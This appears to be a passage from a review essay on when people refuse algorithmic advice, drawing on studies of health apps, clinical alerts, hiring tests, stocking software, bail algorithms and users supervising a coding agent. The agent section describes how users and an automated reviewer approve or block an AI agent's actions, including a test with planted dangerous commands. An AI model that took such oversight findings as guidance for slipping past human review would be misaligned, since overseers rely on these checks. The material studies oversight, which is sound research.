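When the app sent nothing, participants took an average of 253 steps in the next half hour. At the start of the trial, a walking suggestion added 271 steps to that number. The average gain over the six weeks was only 59 steps, and by day 29 the researchers could no longer detect an effect. Suggestions to take a break from sitting had no detectable effect on steps.

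By day 29, a participant who was always available would have received about 84 suggestions. The trial compared moments with and without a suggestion at the same stage, so a general drop in walking would not by itself explain the decline in the suggestions' effect. Seewald and colleagues discuss the decline as habituation, which seems likely. Some participants may also have begun to take the same walks without a prompt, which would shrink the effect too.

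These results cast doubt on the second prediction, because people who could refuse any suggestion and still get the next one responded less and less. But the app could not detect whether participants read or followed a suggestion, so the trial cannot show whether the people who ignored early suggestions were the ones who stopped responding.

Later work has tried to preserve the effect by sending fewer and better-timed messages. Qian and colleagues recommend sending prompts only when they are likely to work, and dropping those that achieve too little to justify the interruption. The second version of HeartSteps sent messages about sitting only to people who had been inactive for the past 40 minutes. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (2026) describes the app's continuing redesign over about a decade.

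The second version had a year-long trial, long enough to show whether people who stop responding ever start again. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* (2025) analyses ten of its participants. The researchers chose people with less than 40% of their data missing on the main measures, which was necessary for their statistical model but probably excluded many people who had lost interest. The University of Michigan's *ADAPT Micro-Randomized Trial (ADAPT MRT)*, which is still enrolling, will follow 60 heart patients for three months.

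### Doctors who see the same reminder again

Hospital and clinic software records each response to a reminder, so researchers can see what people do after refusing one. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders they received.

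About a quarter of the reminders were repeats: the same clinician had already seen the reminder for the same patient that year. Clinicians accepted 12.1% of repeats when they had refused the first reminder, compared with 48.1% when they had accepted it.

This pattern can arise even when refusing a reminder has no effect on later responses, so it does not show that one refusal leads to another. Suppose 40 of every 100 reminders suit the patient. Each time, clinicians accept a random half of the suitable ones, depending on how busy they are, and none of the others. The first time, they accept 20 reminders and refuse 80. When the reminders return, they accept 10 of the 20 they accepted before, or 50%, and 10 of the 80 they refused, or 12.5%. These percentages are very close to the real ones, although the first response in this example has no effect on the second.

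The example shows why we cannot tell from the records whether refusals are harmless. It also suggests a benefit of asking again. If the software had dropped every reminder after one refusal, it would have lost the 10 that clinicians accepted the second time, though it would also have avoided 70 interruptions that achieved nothing.

Later acceptance was even rarer with drug alerts, where clinicians refused 99.9% of repeats after refusing the first alert. But they accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts overall, so an earlier refusal could have reduced acceptance only slightly.

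### Too many prompts, poor prompts, or the habit of refusing

People may stop responding because they get too many prompts, because the prompts are poor, or because each refusal makes the next one easier. A designer could send fewer prompts in the first case and better ones in the second. In the third, earlier refusals would make people more likely to refuse even a good prompt.

Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance was about 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit. If the extra reminders caused this drop, adding a fourth reminder would reduce the total number accepted by about 7%, because clinicians would receive a third more reminders but accept them at a 30% lower rate. The typical clinician in the study already received 3.2 per visit. But the study compared different clinicians, and those who get more reminders may have patients with more complicated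 illnesses.

Acceptance was also about 10% lower for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Ancker and colleagues suspect that repeats add little information and so work like false alarms. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, which suggests that general busyness was not the main problem.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation by following six new reminders from the month they first appeared. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Later in the season, more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, so clinicians may have been right to refuse it. However, they cite another study in which doctors' responses to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Repeated exposure seems to reduce responses to some messages but not to others.

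Research on alarms more strongly supports poor quality as a cause. Ancker and colleagues summarise experiments and other studies in which frequent false alarms make people less responsive, whether or not they realise it. The share of alarms people respond to may come to roughly match the share that are real. If one alarm in five is real and a nurse responds to one in five without knowing which are real, she will miss four fifths of the real emergencies.

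Recent hospital research fits this explanation. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices, and 30 of the studies reported mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have signalled a real decline in a patient's condition, and sometimes switched alarms off. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant described dismissing a reminder about a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when the participant had opened the record for another purpose, though the same reminder might have been welcome later.

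It is still difficult to separate the effect of better alerts from the effect of fewer alerts. In one hospital study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the share of alerts that pharmacists refused fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant ones. The pharmacists may not have changed their behaviour. If the hospital had removed 50 of every 100 alerts, and pharmacists had already been refusing all 50, they would still have refused 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

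None of these studies isolates the effect of habitually refusing advice. Someone who has dismissed a hundred poor alerts may dismiss a good one by reflex, but that reflex could come from the poor quality of the earlier alerts rather than from the act of dismissing them.

### A mental-health app with more or less guidance

Two field studies examined apps that people used in daily life and could ignore. Pieritz, Khwaja and colleagues (2021), in *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps*, tested an app with 102 activities, such as relaxation recordings and journaling exercises. They asked participants to complete at least one activity a day for a week. One group received a daily email recommending a particular activity. Another received a general reminder to use the app and could find two recommendations at a time on the app's home screen. Both groups could refuse any recommendation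 and choose from the app's library instead.

| | Daily recommendation | General reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Activities completed (median) | 7 | 19 |
| Share that the app or email had recommended | 60% | 25% |
| Typical share of activities rated "thumbs up" | 85% | 100% |

The group with more freedom completed nearly three times as many activities and rated them more highly. Pieritz and colleagues write that the guided group completed more of the recommended activities, but the figures support this only as a share of the activities each group completed. Multiplying each group's median by its overall share of recommended activities gives about four for the guided group (60% of 7) and nearly five for the freer group (25% of 19). This estimate is rough, but the freer group does not seem to have followed much less advice, and it completed far more activities that were not recommended.

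The guided group's median was exactly one activity a day. Participants may have treated the emailed activity, or a substitute, as the day's assignment and then stopped. If so, specific advice reduced activity by suggesting how much was enough, rather than by provoking resistance. Afterwards, about 78% of participants said they preferred to have the app choose activities for them.

The recommendations were not personalised, although Pieritz and colleagues had led participants to believe they were. This kept the accuracy of the advice from affecting the comparison, but it also meant that participants lost little by refusing a recommendation. Better advice might have favoured the guided group.

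The study provides little evidence on whether freedom to refuse advice keeps people using an app. Of 700 people who registered, Pieritz and colleagues analysed the 218 who used the app on at least four days and completed the final questionnaire. All of them received payment, and daily messages warned that skipping a step would disqualify them. The 218 included 97 people who had received the daily recommendations and 80 who had received the general reminders. If these two groups started out equal in size, slightly more of those given recommendations stayed to the end.

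### Refusing today and asking again tomorrow

Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, studied more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook. Nobody recruited or paid them, so they were freer to leave than the participants in the mental-health study. An easy HabitLab intervention might display a timer, while a hard one might close the page after a countdown. Harder interventions saved more time. The median Facebook visit lasted 199 seconds with no intervention, 185 with an easy one, 161 with a medium one and 135 with a hard one.

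Users could change the difficulty of the interventions, and they typically moved from harder ones to easier ones over time. More than half eventually chose to have no interventions but kept the extension installed. Being able to refuse may have kept these people from uninstalling it, but they no longer got any help.

In a second study, Kovacs and colleagues varied how often HabitLab asked users which difficulty they wanted. Frequent questions drove significantly more users away, but occasional questions helped to keep them. This is some of the better evidence that letting people modify a system's behaviour makes them stay, since the researchers assigned the frequency at random and users could leave at any time.

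In the third study, users could save their choice for an hour, a day or a week. They still chose "no intervention" most often, but their most common request was for HabitLab to ask again at the next visit, and they kept making this pair of choices. Kovacs and colleagues conclude that people expected to accept a harder intervention soon and kept putting it off. Some users may instead have chosen whichever answer got them to Facebook fastest, but that would not explain why they left the extension installed.

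These users had asked for help with a habit, so their refusals did not necessarily mean that the advice was wrong. Software that treated each refusal as a lasting preference, like the adaptive platform in Johari and Schmit's model, would gradually stop intervening, although many users still seemed to want it to try. Software that kept intervening however often users refused would probably lose them. Asking again gives users another chance to accept, but in HabitLab they usually did not.

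### The effect of one refusal

None of these studies measures how refusing one piece of advice affects the chance of accepting the next when the advice is equally good. HeartSteps randomised the suggestions but not the responses to them. In the clinics, a reminder that suited a patient badly the first time would often do so again. HabitLab's users chose how hard their interventions would be, so the advice changed along with their willingness to take it.

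Researchers can't order randomly chosen people to refuse without changing what a refusal means, but they can make refusing easier for some people at random. An app like HeartSteps could let some participants dismiss a suggestion with one tap and require two taps from others. The next day, it could send everyone an equally good suggestion, with the same way of dismissing it for both groups. Suppose 60% of the one-tap group and 40% of the two-tap group refuse the first suggestion, and 30% and 34% of each whole group, respectively, accept the next. Per 100 people, the easier button would have led to 20 more refusals of the first suggestion and 4 fewer acceptances of the second. This would mean that refusing the first suggestion instead of accepting it lowered the chance of accepting the next by 20 percentage points among people whose first response depended on the button.

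The estimate would be wrong if the extra tap annoyed people enough to affect their response the next day. The app would also need to record whether participants saw and followed each suggestion, which HeartSteps could not do. To test the effect of continuing to make suggestions, the researchers would need another group whose suggestions stopped after the first refusal. They could then compare the later benefits of continued suggestions with the burden of more interruptions.

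## Records of deployed systems: whether users are right when they refuse

Systems in daily use leave records of thousands of refusals by people doing their real jobs, but these records seldom show whether a refusal corrected a mistake or introduced one. If a manager turns down the applicant that a hiring test favours and picks someone else, the firm finds out how long the person she hired stays in the job, but never how long the other applicant would have stayed.

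Comparing the results of refused and accepted advice does not show whether users are right to refuse, because people tend to refuse in unusual cases. A doctor who overrides a dosing program mainly for her sickest patients will have worse results in those cases, even if she is right every time. She may also have information that the program lacks, such as what the patient told her that morning. A researcher who has only the program's data cannot tell a well-informed refusal from a careless one.

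### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied a test that 15 firms used to fill low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants completed an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated each of them green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. The firms encouraged managers to consider the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred. A manager who ignored one rating still received the next.

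The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Among workers who had left, half had stayed 99 days or less, and they had spent the first several weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues could not tell whether any single decision was right, so they compared managers. If managers overrule the test only when they know something it doesn't measure, managers who overrule it often should make better hires than those who rarely do. If they make worse hires, at least some of their decisions must come from bias or mistakes.

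An exception, in the study's terms, is a yellow applicant who gets a job while a green one does not, or a red applicant who gets one while a yellow or green one does not. Some managers have more opportunity for exceptions than others, because they see more low-rated applicants. The measure corrects for this:

exception rate = (yellows hired × greens passed over + reds hired × greens and yellows passed over) ÷ largest number possible

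Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant was hired ahead of two greens, which counts as two exceptions. If she had hired both yellows, each would have been hired ahead of three greens, making six exceptions, so her exception rate is two out of six, or one third.

The average rate was 22%. Among managers at the same location, those whose rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, after allowing for the number and ratings of their applicants.

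Hoffman and colleagues could also partly check how applicants whom managers passed over would have done, because some of them got a job at the same firm a month or more later. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed roughly 14% longer than that red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed roughly 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to mean much. If the managers had been acting on good private information, the people they chose first should have stayed longer.

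The records did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would wrongly appear to have made exceptions. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. They also checked whether managers were accepting less loyal workers in exchange for higher productivity. In the six firms that supplied data on output per hour, workers hired by managers who made many exceptions were no more productive.

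Even so, optional advice was better than none. Although managers could ignore the test, workers hired after a location adopted it stayed just over 25% longer than those hired before. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that the gain was about 26% at a location where managers made exceptions at the average rate, but only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

These managers had little chance to improve, because they generally did not supervise the people they hired. The jobs they filled were also simple and solitary. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's impressions may be more useful in hiring for skilled jobs, and that taking away discretion could demoralise managers or stop the few who use it well from doing so.

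### Merchants who overruled a stocking system

A company can estimate how the rejected option would have turned out by following its software in some places and its staff in others. A car parts retailer did this in an experiment that Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) describe in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. The software recommended removing certain products from certain stores, and merchants, the employees who manage the product range, could decide to keep them. For each product, the company followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores concerned and the merchant in the rest.

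Each product was therefore subject to both decisions at once and served as its own comparison, so it did not matter whether merchants had picked unusual products to defend. The researchers also did not need to find out what the merchants knew, because any useful knowledge would show up in the profits.

On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. This is likely because the software had little sales history for a new product, while a merchant might know which new car models would soon need the part. For an old product, the software had a long history to use, and the merchant may have been reluctant to drop the product.

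A later experiment at a chain of car-parts shops had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele compared products that an algorithm stocked by itself with products for which merchants could first change the sales forecast. The changes raised profitability by 4.92%.

The merchants in the later experiment corrected one of the algorithm's inputs rather than reversing its decision, and the algorithm then worked out the stock levels. This resembles the right to modify advice that Floridi and colleagues want alongside the right to ignore it. It may make better use of what merchants know, since someone can estimate next year's demand well without being good at weighing it against storage costs. But nobody has randomly assigned merchants to one kind of control or the other, and the two experiments differed in other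 ways, so the reason for the contrast is uncertain.

Kesavan and colleagues also show why useful knowledge is not enough. A merchant's changes add scatter of their own, and they improve a forecast only if they cancel enough of the algorithm's error. If we leave aside any constant bias, the effect on the variance of the error is:

change in variance = variance of the adjustments + 2 × covariance of the adjustments with the algorithm's errors

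The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. In the experiment, the adjustments had a variance of about 2,361, and the covariance was about −2,065. The total variance therefore fell by about 1,768. If the covariance had been −1,000, the merchants would still have tended to adjust in the right direction, but their changes would have made the forecasts worse.

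The merchants adjusted forecasts almost as often for products where this did not help as for products where it did. Among established products, they changed the forecast for 82% of the highest earners and 79% of the lowest earners, but only the highest earners became significantly more profitable. Across all 17,476 products, the entire gain came from the 30% that earned the most. Adjustments to the other 70% did slightly more harm than good, so the chain could have saved its 24 merchants most of that work.

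Sales forecasts are easier to judge than most advice, because the eventual sales can be compared with both the original forecast and the changed one. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets made this comparison for around 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually improved accuracy, while upward ones were more likely to reduce it. One possible explanation is that people raise forecasts because they hope to sell more, but probably need a definite reason to lower them.

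### Judges who overruled a risk algorithm

In bail decisions, even the result of the judge's actual choice may be hidden. If a judge releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice, the court will learn whether the defendant fails to appear or is arrested again. If the judge detains the defendant, the court can't observe what would have happened on release, so a wrongful detention doesn't show up as a mistake.

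In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed quasi-experimental methods for this problem. These methods use comparisons in existing records that come close to random assignment. For example, if chance largely determines which judge hears a case, a lenient judge will release some defendants whom a strict colleague would have detained. How these defendants behave after release suggests how the strict judge's detained defendants would have behaved. The data come from a US city and start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

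90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overruled it. Most of them chose which cases to overrule no better than chance. By the earlier calculation, letting them refuse the advice improves decisions only if the advice does more harm than good.

The other 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overruled it. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely than the other judges to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

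An average for all judges would have hidden this minority. There may be a similar minority among the hiring managers, whose results show only that those who refused more often did worse as a group. A few users may be excellent at judging when to refuse even if most are poor at it, and removing everyone's right to refuse would stop those few from correcting the system.

### What a high refusal rate means

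Hospitals have many refusals to study, but the refusal rate alone is especially hard to interpret there. In research by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which could mean that the clinicians were careless or that the alerts were useless.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians were right to override alerts, so somebody has to read the patients' records and judge each override. Suppose clinicians at two hospitals override 95 of every 100 alerts. At the first, 94 of the 95 overridden alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so the clinicians made one mistake and the hospital should fix its software. At the second, only 45 were irrelevant, so the clinicians made 50 mistakes.

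Reviewers have to judge refusals separately for each type of alert. A warning that two drugs duplicate each other may appear when a doctor is deliberately replacing one with the other, and she can safely dismiss it. A warning that a dose is too high for a patient with weak kidneys may alert her to something she overlooked. An overall figure for appropriate overrides could combine near-perfect decisions about duplicates with poor ones about doses for patients with weak kidneys. Reviewers see only what the doctor wrote down, so they may count a refusal as wrong when she had a good reason but didn't record it.

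### People supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands. Its user can let it work, stop it or correct it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people do this with Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

When Anthropic did the study, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 past sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%.

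Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude Code does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Users exercise optionality when they interrupt the agent and then carry on with it. If every interruption ended the session, a user who interrupts 9% of turns would have to start again after about 11 turns on average. Anthropic's article doesn't report how often users carry on, but it does give their reasons for interrupting. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in another 5% they changed what they were asking for. Both reasons make sense mainly for someone who expects the agent to continue. In about 14% of cases, users had received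 enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

These figures come from the developer, and Claude itself classified the reasons. They do not show whether the interruptions were right, since a user who corrects the agent may be mistaken about her own code. They also do not show that the ability to interrupt keeps people using the product, since everyone had it and anyone who gave up early never became an experienced user. More experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

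Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tests users' discernment more directly. Users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. The high approval rate for permission requests is as ambiguous as the high override rate for drug alerts, because most commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve them too.

To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The company compared the testers' responses with those of auto mode, in which a separate program reviews each action and blocks the risky ones.

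| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like habituation, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

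The experiment avoids the usual difficulty of judging whether a refusal was right, because the correct answer was known in advance. But every planted command was dangerous, so the experiment didn't test whether safe commands would be allowed, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also weren't risking their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of the gap, because it is so large.

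Many users were already avoiding the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Floridi and colleagues predict a similar reaction to software that intrudes too much, but here people kept using the agent and gave up the chance to refuse its actions.

In auto mode, software makes the routine refusals instead of the user. When it blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user, so one refusal does not end the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given how the testers performed, that advice will help only if requests to approve such changes are rare enough for people to read them.

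### Who takes the blame

If users often cannot tell good advice from bad, a right to refuse may benefit the system's owner more than anyone else. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that a right to override can legitimise a poor system and shift the blame for its errors to its user. An agency that buys a flawed risk tool can tell critics that an official always makes the final decision. If the official can't recognise the tool's mistakes, her power to override it protects nobody, but she can still be blamed for the decision.

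The bail study supports part of this argument. Nine in ten judges there did no better than chance when they overruled the algorithm, so it would have been wrong to defend the algorithm by assuming that judges in general would catch its errors.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright finds this consistent with the idea that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. If so, judges who refuse a recommendation would face the kind of penalty that McLaughlin and Spiess describe in their model.

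Holding judges more closely to account does not necessarily improve their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards they returned to their usual rate. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

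The reply to Green is that removing the override leaves the system's errors uncorrected. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, gives examples from pricing software that ran without supervision. One program that tracked competitors' prices priced a textbook at $23 million. In another case, software priced thousands of products at a penny, and many small sellers lost up to £100,000. Almost any employee would have refused those prices. The merchants who kept products with growing sales in stock and the best tenth of the judges corrected less obvious mistakes.

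This is a good reason to keep the override, but it does not resolve Green's complaint about using the override as an excuse. An agency can let officials overrule a tool and still have to show that the tool works well enough without them. If the agency wants to count the override as a safeguard, it should first test whether its officials catch errors, for instance by planting some, as Anthropic did.

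An agency that wants to let only its best officials refuse may have trouble identifying them. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting discretion mainly for managers who make many exceptions, which would leave the others free to use what they know. But a rule based on how often people refuse could restrict the wrong people, since a judge with unusually good information may have reason to refuse more often than her colleagues. The court would have to evaluate her by her results, which it can observe only if it has let her overrule the algorithm many times.
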